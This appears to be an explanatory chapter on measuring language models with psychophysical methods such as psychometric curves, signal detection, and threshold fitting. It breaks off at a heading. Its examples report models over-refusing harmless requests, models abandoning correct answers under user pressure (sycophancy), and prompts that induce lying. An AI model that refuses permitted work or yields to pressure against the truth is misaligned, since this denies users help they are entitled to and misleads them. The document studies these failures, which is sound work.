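# Psychophysical methods for measuring the sensitivities and thresholds of AI systems

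## Thresholds, sensitivity and response bias: the basic ideas

Psychophysics is the branch of experimental psychology that measures how an observer's responses depend on the strength of a stimulus. For example, it measures how bright a light must be before a person reports it, or how much heavier one weight must be than another before the person can tell them apart. The methods require a stimulus whose strength can be varied and responses that can be counted. Both are available with neural networks, and researchers now make the same kinds of measurements on them by varying the contrast of an image or the strength of the evidence in a prompt.

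A safety comparison shows what the methods are for. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 language models on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. On one set of prompts, OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B produced unsafe content for 29.71% of the harmful prompts and Llama-3-8B for only 0.30%. Llama looks far better at recognizing harm. But Llama also refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts, against 0.26% for DeepSeek, and a model that refuses at the slightest provocation will block harmful requests without recognizing much of anything. (The audit counts a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe, so the first pair of figures does not measure refusal alone.)

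Suppose that model A refuses 84 of 100 harmful requests and model B refuses 50. If A also refuses 50 of 100 harmless requests and B refuses 16, the models separate harmful from harmless equally well. Each makes 66 errors, but most of A's are refusals of harmless requests. If both models instead refuse 16 of the harmless requests, A separates the two kinds better. The refusal rates on harmful requests are the same in both cases, so they cannot show on their own whether A separates the requests better than B.

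### The psychometric function

A psychometric function gives the probability of a response at each stimulus level, meaning each value of the one property that the experimenter varies. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, a guide to fitting such curves, write it (in slightly different letters) as

P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) F(x)

Here x is the stimulus level and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F has two parameters, a threshold that sets its position along the x axis and a slope that sets its steepness at the threshold. The guess rate g is how often the response occurs with no stimulus, and it sets the floor. The lapse rate l is how often the response fails to occur with an unmistakable stimulus, so the ceiling is 1 − l. The factor in brackets is the distance between the floor and the ceiling.

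Take an image model that must say whether a picture contains a faint striped pattern, and let x be the contrast of the pattern. With a guess rate of 0.10, a lapse rate of 0.04 and a logistic F centered on 8% contrast, an invented but typical curve runs like this:

| Contrast | 0% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 10% | 16% | 28% | 53% | 78% | 90% | 96% |

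With no pattern in the picture, the model answers yes 10% of the time, and 4% contrast barely changes that rate. Between 6% and 10% contrast, the rate climbs from 28% to 78%, and small changes in contrast have the most effect in this range. By 16% contrast the curve has flattened, and more contrast will not help because the remaining failures, on 4% of trials, are unrelated to how visible the pattern is.

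The threshold is 8%, where F reaches one half. The model answers yes 53% of the time there, rather than 50%, because the curve's floor is further above 0% than its ceiling is below 100%. Defining the threshold as the point of 50% yes answers would give 7.8% instead. That difference is trivial, but in a task where guessing alone gives 50% correct, the midpoint of F falls near 75% correct. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the response probability at that point is also reported.

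Near the threshold, the slope is about 14 percentage points of yes answers per extra point of contrast. Between 7% and 9% contrast, the model's yes answers rise from 39% to 67%. A second model with the same threshold and three times the slope would go from 20% to 86% over the same range. Olman (2022), in *Psychometric Functions*, attributes the S shape to observers not always giving the same answer to the same stimulus. A shallow slope points to noisy responses, so the slope can help an experimenter judge whether noise is the reason two observers differ in threshold.

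Leaving the lapse rate out of a fit can badly distort the estimated slope. Wichmann and Hill describe a person who answers 49 trials correctly at the strongest stimulus level, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong. If the fit assumes that nobody ever lapses, this one trial cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit allows a small lapse rate, the slope hardly changes (1.062). Language models sometimes answer in the wrong format or run out of output length, and these failures affect a fit in the same way.

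Wichmann and Hill cap the lapse rate at 0.06 and take anything higher from a human observer as a sign that the experiment went wrong. This rule is not safe to apply to language models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether using a particular tool was wise in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They graded each question from −3 (the tool makes things much worse) to +3 (it helps a great deal). They could locate the 50% point reasonably well for 21 models run without step-by-step reasoning. For the median model among these, the rate of yes answers leveled off near one half even on plainly helpful actions, and in nine models it never reached one half at any level. These models are reluctant to answer yes, so the plateau should not be read as a lapse rate of 50%. Where the data never cross 50%, the threshold comes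 from the fitted curve rather than from observed answers, so Dong and colleagues trust only its sign and its rank among models.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Even a clean threshold from yes/no answers depends on both what observers can sense and how readily they report it. The review *Signal-detection methods in personality and perception* lists this confound among the faults of classical thresholds.

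Suppose that every 4 percentage points of contrast raise the average evidence for a pattern by one standard deviation of its random variation, and that the model answers yes whenever the evidence passes a fixed cutoff. If the cutoff leads the model to answer yes to 10% of blank pictures, the threshold, where yes answers reach 50%, is a contrast of 5.1%. Lowering the cutoff until the model answers yes to 30% of blank pictures more than halves the threshold, to 2.1%, even though the model detects the pattern no better than before.

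Signal detection theory starts from exactly this picture. As Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets it out, the observer boils everything down to a single number, the strength of the evidence, which varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus does not. The observer responds when that number exceeds a criterion. Each trial then ends in one of four ways. For refusal, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treat a harmful request as the signal and refusing as the response:

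| | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless request | False alarm | Correct rejection |

"Correct rejection" is an awkward name here because the model does *not* refuse the request. The name refers to rejecting the idea that the request is harmful. Refusing to explain "How to kill a python process" would be a false alarm. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this question as an example of a harmless one that contains alarming words.

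Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the responses separate signal trials from the rest. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the model needs before it reports a signal, so a model with a higher criterion reports signals less readily. Calculating either measure requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If the criterion falls and sensitivity stays the same, hits and false alarms both increase. If sensitivity rises, the model can get more hits without more false alarms.

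Comparing both kinds of error can help show whether two models differ in sensitivity or only in criterion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 5 as a coding agent, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Because both rates rose, a lower criterion for refusing could explain some or all of the gain, and the actual rates would be needed to determine how much. *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Sonnet 5 has modestly more false negatives and modestly more false positives than the larger Opus 4.8. A shift in criterion alone can't increase both kinds of error, so this difference points to lower sensitivity in Sonnet 5.

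Accuracy, the usual benchmark score, fails to separate sensitivity from response bias, as does a refusal rate. Dong and colleagues cite two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, that score 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma usually doesn't call the tool, even in cases that need it, while Phi calls it most of the time, often without good reason. A developer would want Gemma to call the tool more often and Phi to call it less.

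The best criterion depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on how often the signal occurs. Landy's example is an airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means a few minutes' delay but a miss may mean the loss of an aircraft. That difference is a reason to set a low criterion, while the rarity of bombs is a reason to set a high one. d′ describes behavior, and a model may recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that their d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones and does not directly measure the ability to recognize harm.

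### Yes/no tasks, forced choice and the just noticeable difference

In a yes/no task, each trial presents one stimulus, with or without the signal, and the observer says whether the signal is there. Refusal has this form even outside an experiment, since the model receives one request and either refuses it or does not. The task does not limit how much the observer's criterion affects the answers, which is a reason to include trials without a signal in every such test.

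In a forced-choice task, the observer compares alternatives, for example by saying which of two pictures contains a pattern. A language model could likewise read two requests and pick out the harmful one. A general reluctance to say yes doesn't affect the result, because yes is not one of the answers. The guess rate is also known in advance. It is one in two with two alternatives and one in four with four. Psychologists often call the task "bias-free", though Landy points out that people tend to favor the first or the second position. A language model can do the same. Forced choice also measures something different from how a model responds to a single request, so a model that picks the harmful request out of every pair might still comply with it when it arrives alone.

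Both tasks can measure a difference between two stimuli as well as the presence of one. The just noticeable difference is the smallest difference that an observer detects at some stated rate. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable set-up, in which a model that accepts images sees two patches of visual noise, left and right, and the stimulus level is the signed difference in their contrast. If such a model answers "right" 25% of the time when the right patch is 3 points weaker (−3) and 75% of the time when it is 5 points stronger (+5), the just noticeable difference is, by a common convention, half the distance between those levels, or 4 points. The midpoint is +1 rather than zero, so the model also leans slightly toward "left".

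Under Weber's law, which holds for many kinds of stimulus, the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the starting level. A person who can just tell 110 grams from 100 needs about 1,100 grams to notice a change from 1,000. The constant ratio, here 0.1, is the Weber fraction. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a Weber fraction in the human range for a Llama model but not for a Mistral model. Both models encode magnitudes internally on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the internal code alone did not predict the behavior.

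The law is named after Ernst Weber, whose experiments with lifted weights gave Gustav Fechner, a physicist by training, the unit he needed to measure sensation. Wozniak (1999), in *Introduction to Elemente der Psychophysik*, dates Fechner's key idea to 22 October 1850. The idea was to gauge the growth of a sensation by the relative increase in physical energy required to produce it. After ten years of work on weights, brightness and distance, Fechner published *Elements of Psychophysics* in 1860. In it he defined the threshold as the stimulus value at which a sensation "begins and disappears", and argued that sensation above it grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. The notion of a criterion came from signal detection theory, which engineers and mathematicians developed in the 1950s for signals in noise. Green and Swets wrote the classic text on it for psychology in 1966. The threshold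 came to be defined as a stimulus level detected with a given probability rather than as a sharp boundary, and researchers began to measure the willingness to report separately.

### What a trial is for a language model

One trial for a language model consists of a prompt, an answer sampled from the model, and a score for that answer. A person in a laboratory can press one of two buttons, but a language model writes paragraphs, which must be classified before they can be scored. Gupta and Tanwisuth had a second language model sort each response into one of six classes without seeing the prompt, and counted only outright refusals as positive responses. A clarifying question about a harmful request therefore counted as a miss. A human rater labeled 105 of the responses and agreed with the second model on 72. Any d′ computed from such data depends on the judge as well as the model being tested.

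In other respects a model makes a more convenient observer than a person. People tire, and Landy cites evidence that their criterion drifts within a single block of trials. An experimenter can start each of a model's trials in an empty conversation, so nothing carries over from the previous trial. The experimenter can also repeat a trial thousands of times. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of an observed rate of 50% from 5 percentage points to 0.5. Gupta and Tanwisuth scored more than 2.4 million responses, whereas Landy's worked example of a human experiment has 120 trials.

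Even ten thousand answers to one prompt show only how the model behaves on that prompt. The sampling settings also affect what repeated answers can show. Al Hasan and Biswas ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so repeating a prompt should only reproduce the same answer. At that setting, the curve for a single prompt takes only the values 0 and 1, and any smooth S shape comes from averaging over different prompts. The slope of the averaged curve then reflects how much the prompts vary rather than how noisy the model is.

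When the answer is a single token such as "yes" or "left", some models let the experimenter read the probability of each answer directly from their output scores, as *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* does, instead of sampling. This is impossible with human observers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, always permit it, but commercial models do not always. Eric Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature for Google's Gemini models, but a user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return the probabilities. According to a post on OpenAI's forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the company's reasoning models have never offered them. The probabilities would be less useful for a reasoning model anyway, because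 the probability of the final "yes" depends on the reasoning the model wrote first, and another sample of that reasoning may lead to a different probability.

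## Choosing what to vary and what to count

Before the first trial, an experimenter has to decide which property of the stimulus to vary, in what units, which response to count, which control trials to include and which sources of randomness to sample. Most of these decisions are easy when the stimulus is a faint pattern in a picture, but harder when the experiment measures how much pressure from a user makes a language model give up a correct answer. Pressure has no obvious unit, a model can give up an answer in several ways, and a sentence that adds pressure also changes the prompt in other respects.

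### Scales and their units

Some stimulus levels are physical quantities, such as the contrast of a picture or the amount of noise in a recording. Others can be computed from the content of the prompt. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question that offers a choice between a sure $500 and a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth $387 on average, or 77% of the sure amount. An experimenter could raise that percentage in steps by raising the prize, and a threshold of 130% would mean the same thing in any laboratory.

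Studies usually vary harm and pressure using a ladder of prompts that somebody wrote, with levels from, say, 1 to 5. Such a scale is ordinal, so its numbers give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Suppose two laboratories each write a pressure ladder, and pressure could be measured in a common unit. The prompts on the first ladder have strengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and those on the second have strengths of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60. A threshold of "level 3.8" then corresponds to a strength of 38 on the first ladder and 18 on the second. Raising the threshold to 4.8 adds 10 units on the first ladder and 34 on the second.

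In practice nobody knows the strengths, so nobody can convert one ladder into the other. There is also no prompt at level 3.8. The data show only that the response rate crosses 50% between the prompts at levels 3 and 4, so it is safer to report that range. Thresholds on the same ladder can still rank two models if the levels are in the right order, but the size of the difference between the thresholds and the slope both depend on the ladder's spacing.

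The spacing can be very uneven. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote seven system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that asked for a preference between blue and red, from an absolute preference for blue at −3 to an absolute preference for red at +3. They then estimated GPT-4o's actual preference from its choices:

| Level in the prompt | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
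| Measured preference | −2.83 | −2.32 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 2.85 |

The three middle prompts have almost the same effect, and nearly all the change comes from the steps between "mild" and "strong". The two rows still have a correlation of 0.96, so a high correlation isn't evidence that the steps are equal.

Even the order of difficulty that people assign to questions may be wrong for a model. In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated how hard the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were for 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, and the median difficulty was about the same under all three labels.

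One remedy is to tie the levels to something outside the scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, define a question's level by how many people it takes to find one who can answer it. At level 3, a random group of 1,000 people should include at least one such person 95% of the time, which means that about 3 people in 1,000 can answer the question. At level 4, about 3 in 10,000 can. The same rule applies to all 18 of their scales, so thresholds can be compared across them. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has a threshold of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, meaning it answers half the questions at that level correctly.

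However, Zhou and colleagues drew this rule of thumb from education statistics, without testing 10,000 people, and GPT-4o assigned the levels by following written descriptions. They also treat the scale as a ratio scale, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3. This looks more like a convention than a measurement, since by their own rule a thousand times fewer people can answer a level 6 question than a level 3 question. A pressure ladder could use a similar anchor, such as the share of people who give in at each level.

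### The response to count

A model under pressure may adopt the user's answer, hedge, or decline to answer. The experimenter should decide in advance which of these counts as giving way and at what point in the conversation to count it. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the user pushes the same answer three times in a row. Two judges label every reply, and the main outcome is the label of the reply after the third push. The study uses the reply before the first push to screen the questions.

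Screening out questions a model can't already answer matters because pressure can't make it abandon an answer it never had, but screening can leave few questions. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which measures how often pressure makes a model's factual answers collapse, only 23 to 37 of 100 questions qualified, depending on the model. Two models' collapse rates may therefore be based on different questions.

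The choice of which response to count also determines whether the curve is monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls. In an example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these options are worth $10, $15 and $5. As the model becomes more averse to risk, it should choose the certain $10 more often and the 1% chance of $500 less often. But it will choose the $30 gamble, the best option on average, most often at some middle level of risk aversion, because it will prefer the $500 gamble when its aversion is very low and the certain $10 when its aversion is very high. The rate of correct answers therefore rises and then falls as risk aversion increases, so the S-shaped function from the previous section does not fit it.

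Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call such a trait a propensity and model the hill as the product of a rising and a falling curve. In slightly different letters, the probability of success for a model with propensity t is

P(t) = σ(s(t − L)) · σ(s(U − t)) / σ(sr)²

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). L and U are the lower and upper limits of the "ideal band" for that question, and r is half the distance between them. The steepness is s = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is a base value, so narrow bands get steeper sides. Dividing by σ(sr)² makes the peak exactly 1. For the question above, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, the curve is:

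| Risk aversion | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4% | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% | 4% |

Success is close to 50% at both limits, so the question has two thresholds. An experimenter who tested only −3 and 1 would find 54% success at both and might conclude that risk aversion makes no difference. Anyone who needs a single threshold can count choices of the sure $10 instead.

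Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' main finding is that propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained classifiers on ratings of the abilities each question demands, then added ratings of the propensities it demands. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On benchmarks the classifiers had not seen, the propensity ratings raised AUC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On familiar benchmarks the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement is real but small, and because the classifiers used the ratings rather than the formula, it is stronger evidence for the ratings than for the exact shape of the hill.

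A bump in a curve can also be noise. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) measures how closely models' choices follow expected utility at five sampling temperatures. For GPT-4o on insurance problems, the probability that this measure declines overall is about 99%, but the probability that it falls at every step is only 12%. A Claude model's results go up and down, consistent with a flat line plus noise. The Claude experiment could reliably detect only slopes of about 36 units or more, so it could have missed a real slope as large as GPT-4o's, which was about 25.

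### Control trials

The simplest way to add pressure to a prompt is to add sentences, but this also changes the prompt's length and often its topic. In one prompt from *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), the user says they have argued for three years that austerity reduces debt, and adds that a supervisor disagrees. If the model's answer changes, the cause might be the user's emotional investment, the supervisor's opinion or just the longer prompt. The paper pairs each such prompt with one that has the same question and evidence but no pressure, which keeps the topic mostly constant but not the length.

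A neutral remark helps separate the effect of pressure from the effect of any extra sentence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) presents a first-person account, asks whether the narrator acted wrongly, and plants a verdict as the model's own answer. The user then applies pressure, makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again this evening, or only asks for a final answer. Comparing the neutral remark with no remark shows the effect of an extra sentence, and comparing pressure with the neutral remark shows what pressure adds. Every account appears with both planted verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", because otherwise a model that tends to answer "acceptable" would seem to yield whenever the planted verdict was "wrong". The results are also averaged over both orders of the two answers.

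*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* keeps the wording of its three pushes fixed and varies only the sentence before them, which contains an appeal to emotion or a fallacy. The control repeats the pushes without that sentence. Because the control also differs in length, comparisons between opening sentences are cleaner than comparisons with the control.

For longer passages, the experimenter can match length exactly. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies in a conversation with a short neutral text, and in another condition repeats that text until it has as many words as the original reply. Comparing results for the short and long neutral texts gives the effect of length alone, and comparing the long neutral text with the original reply gives the effect of content.

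*Rift* (2026) compares the complexity of a model's internal activity under prompts that ask for honest answers and prompts that ask for lies. Complexity was 49% higher for lies, but the lying prompts were longer. Padding the honest prompts with neutral tokens reduced the difference to 33%, so length accounted for about a third of the original difference. *Rift* attributes the rest to deception, but the lying prompts were also role-play instructions, which padding does not control for.

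Filler can also affect results. In *Score × Decoder* (2026), inserting a countdown in the prompt improved the results of a base model (one not trained as an assistant), while a row of dots had little or no effect. A pilot test with and without the filler would detect such an effect.

Length can also be mistaken for difficulty. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, it gets all ten sums in a set right only about 60% of the time, even though no single sum is harder. Zhou and colleagues rate length separately, as "volume".

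Changes that carry no information can have large effects. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve open-weight models play classic games from economics and psychology. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. In another game, where agents must settle on a shared name, agents running several of the models agreed immediately, always on the name at the top of the list. But every agent saw the same list, and the program replaced any unreadable reply with the top name. When each agent got its own shuffled list and the program replaced unreadable replies with random names, the agents still agreed but took at least 50% longer. Bin Tareaf had first interpreted the immediate agreement as a sign that the models were not negotiating, but withdrew that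 explanation.

### Samples, items and wordings

Trials at the same stimulus level differ in the model's random sampling of answers, the items (the questions or requests), and the wording around the items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the first two by splitting the total variance into the variance between items and the average variance within an item.

Suppose that at some level of pressure a model gives way on 50% of trials overall, and that this rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which 0.3² = 0.09 lies between questions and the remaining 0.16 within them. The standard error of the estimated rate then depends heavily on how the trials are spread:

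| Questions | Answers per question | Trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3 points |

The usual formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for any 100 trials. When all 100 are answers to one question, the true standard error is six times larger, because that question may be unusual. This can't be detected from the data, because they include no other question for comparison.

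*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and then for more wordings. Some repetition is still useful for estimating noise, which is impossible with one run per condition, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three. Repetition also helps when comparing two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis uses single answers and does not pair them by question. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

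Wording is the easiest source of variation to overlook. *Knowledge After Collapse* compared its standard pressure script with 12 others by two writers. On average, collapse rates were lower with the new scripts, by 13 points for one model, 22 for a second and 29 for a third, so the standard script alone would have overstated how often the models collapse. Rates also varied across scripts, with standard deviations of 8 to 13 points.

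If results vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with 100 questions and one wording has a standard error of about 11 points instead of 5, and adding questions can't bring it below 10. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the number of questions increases, because they shrink around the result for one particular wording. The effect of wording is sometimes small. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the MMLU prompt. But in a pressure experiment, the wording is the stimulus, not just a way of presenting the question. A ladder therefore needs several wordings at every level, because otherwise a bump in the curve may just reflect one unusually persuasive sentence.

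Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the sampling noise but leaves the other two sources in place. It also distorts the curve. In the contrast example from the previous section, yes answers rise from 28% at 6% contrast to 53% at 8%. If these probabilities hold for every picture at a given contrast, a model at temperature 0, which always gives its more probable answer, would say no to every picture at 6% or below and yes to every picture at 8% or above. The guess rate and lapse rate would fall to zero and the slope would become infinite, leaving only the point where yes answers cross 50% unchanged.

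Identical answers can also be mistaken for reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a deterministic model judge gets a reliability of 1.000 when it rescores the same responses, even if rephrasing the instruction would change its scores. Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers, however. Messing cites evidence that accuracy can vary between runs with a standard deviation as high as nine points. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes that token probabilities, when they are available, can be used to recover the distribution of answers even at temperature 0.

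### Checking that the threshold tracks the stimulus

A model can produce a clean threshold that has little to do with the quantity the experimenter meant to measure. One check is to change something that should move the threshold to a known value. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so a responder who wants points should accept any offer above zero, though people tend to reject offers below about 30. In a second version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so a responder who wants points should reject any offer below 40.

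Each model received nine offers between 10 and 50 points, twenty times each, in both versions. Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold in the right place. It was also the only model with reasoning training. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Three never formed a threshold, including Qwen3-8B, which accepted 10 points when it could have had 40.

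Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the normal game. In the second version it had one at 30, the human value, so it accepted offers of 33 and 37 that were worth less than a rejection. Bin Tareaf thinks the model memorized this boundary from the literature on human players. Whatever the cause, the model's answers did change at 30, but the change did not follow the payoffs. All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the proportions may not hold for frontier models.

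The overall rejection rate would not have shown any of this. A perfect responder in the second version rejects the six of nine offers that are below 40, a rate of 67%, and a model that rejects two thirds of offers at random has the same rate. The choice of levels also mattered, because only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish a model that follows the payoffs from one that copies people. When the models made the offers themselves, seven of nine responders never saw an offer in that range.

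## Estimating a threshold from fixed stimulus levels

In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter picks a handful of stimulus levels in advance, presents each one the same number of times, and fits a curve to the response rates. The stimuli are called constant because their levels don't change during the experiment.

Suppose a bank wants to know how many warning signs a payment record must contain before a language model flags the payment as fraud. The example and its numbers are invented. The experimenter prepares records with one to six signs, such as a new device or a payment at 3 a.m., and collects 40 answers at each level. The last row of the table comes from a logistic curve fitted to the counts.

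| Warning signs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of 40 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 22 | 34 | 38 |
| Observed rate | 2.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 55% | 85% | 95% |
| Fitted rate | 1.9% | 7.2% | 23.9% | 55.7% | 83.5% | 95.3% |

### Choosing the levels

The levels should span the whole curve, because answers near the middle help most in estimating the threshold, while answers toward the ends help more with the slope. In this example, level 4 supplies about 35% of the information about the threshold but less than 1% of the information about the slope. Levels 2 and 6 together supply nearly half of the information about the slope. An experimenter who tested only levels 4 to 6 would still get a usable threshold, but would have to guess where flags begin because there would be no data from that region.

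Two more levels would improve the design. Records with no warning signs would give the guess rate, which is needed to judge whether the single flag at level 1 was a response to the sign or a false alarm. Unmistakably fraudulent records would give the lapse rate.

Using fixed levels assumes that the experimenter already knows roughly where the curve lies. If the model needed 15 signs, all six levels would give rates near zero, and the 240 answers would not locate the threshold. A pilot with five answers at each of a few widely spaced levels usually prevents this, and adaptive methods avoid it by adjusting the levels as the answers come in.

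### Fitting the curve

With the guess rate and the lapse rate set to zero, the logistic psychometric function is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − m)))

where m is the 50% threshold and b is the slope. Any choice of m and b gives a probability for the observed counts. Maximum likelihood picks the pair that makes the counts most probable, which means maximizing

log L = Σ [ y ln P(x) + (n − y) ln(1 − P(x)) ]

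where y is the number of responses at level x, n is the number of trials there, and the sum runs over the levels. Standard statistics software does this in a fraction of a second.

For the payment records, the best fit has m = 3.83 and b = 1.39. Other points on the curve can be calculated from m and b. The 10% point is m − ln(9)/b, or 2.25, and the 90% point is 5.42. Each record contains a whole number of warning signs, so a threshold of 3.83 means only that the curve crosses 50% between three and four signs.

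Sometimes no best fit exists. If the model flagged 0, 0, 0, 40, 40 and 40 records, a steeper curve would always fit better, and any threshold between 3 and 4 would fit equally well. Software may report a huge slope, or a threshold of 3.5 with a meaningless standard error. Such data can easily occur with a single prompt at temperature 0. The experimenter can report the two levels on either side of the jump, or add levels between them if the stimulus allows.

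### Checking the fit and allowing for lapses

The deviance is a common measure of misfit. It is twice the difference between the log likelihood of a curve that passes through every observed rate and that of the fitted curve. If the statistical model is right, the deviance should be close to the number of levels minus the number of fitted parameters, here 6 − 2 = 4, and should exceed 9.5 only about 5% of the time. For the payment records it is 0.2. Real data seldom fit this well, and such a low value from real trials would be a reason to check the data for mistakes.

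In Wichmann and Hill's example of the blinking observer, described earlier, one wrong answer reduced the estimated slope by nearly half. A milder case can be harder to notice. Suppose the experimenter adds records with seven and eight warning signs. At each level, the model flags 38 of 40 records, and its other two answers are cut off before the verdict.

| Fit | Slope | 10% point | 50% point | Deviance |
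|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–6, no lapse rate | 1.39 | 2.25 | 3.83 | 0.2 |
| Levels 1–8, no lapse rate | 1.16 | 2.02 | 3.91 | 7.0 |
| Levels 1–8, lapse rate estimated at 3.9% | 1.49 | 2.29 | 3.79 | 0.8 |

Without a lapse rate, the fit can account for the four cut-off answers only with a curve that is still rising at level 8, which makes the whole curve flatter. The threshold moves only a little, but the slope falls by a sixth and the 10% point shifts by almost a quarter of a level, even though the model's behavior at low levels has not changed.

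The overall check does not detect this, because a deviance of 7.0 is unremarkable with eight levels and two parameters. But more than half of that deviance comes from level 8, where the curve predicts about one failure in 116 answers and the data contain two in 40. Examining the misfit at each level is therefore worthwhile, especially at the top of the curve.

Estimating the lapse rate from few easy trials can itself distort the fit, because when the data stop at 95%, a curve that has leveled off looks like one that is still rising slowly. The remedy is to run more trials at unmistakable stimulus levels. With language models, it is often better to count unreadable answers separately and report their rate, so that the fit doesn't have to account for them.

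### Putting an interval on the threshold

A bootstrap estimates how much the threshold would vary if someone repeated the experiment. The simplest version draws 40 answers at random from the 40 at each level, allowing repeats. It then refits the curve and records the threshold. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds form a 95% confidence interval. For the payment records, it runs from about 3.6 to 4.1. The interval for the 10% point is wider, about 1.8 to 2.7, because few flags occur at the low levels. Estimating thresholds for the much rarer responses that matter for safety requires other methods.

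A simple formula, useful for planning, gives nearly the same answer. The standard error of the threshold is about 1 / (b √(n ΣP(1 − P))), where n is the number of answers per level and the sum is over the levels. This gives 0.27 for 10 answers per level, 0.14 for 40 and 0.07 for 160.

Both calculations treat the 240 answers as independent. Suppose instead that the 40 answers at each level were four answers to each of ten payment records, to which the experimenter added warning signs one at a time. Suppose also that some records look more suspicious than others from the start, so their thresholds vary with a standard deviation of one level. The bootstrap should then draw ten whole records at a time, each with all its answers. The interval grows to about 3.2 to 4.5, two and a half times its previous width. Collecting 400 answers per record at each level instead of four would hardly narrow the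 interval, but using 40 records instead of ten would halve its width.

A good fit does not rule out this problem. Every record appears at every level, so an unusually suspicious set of ten records raises all six rates together and shifts the curve to the left without changing its shape.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) resamples whole problems in this way when estimating the problem difficulty at which AI systems succeed half the time. The resulting intervals can be very wide when there are few problems. For one system tested on only 19, the 90% interval ran from 0.82 to more than 100 hours of human work, because some resampled sets produced nearly flat curves.

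### Smooth averages and abrupt items

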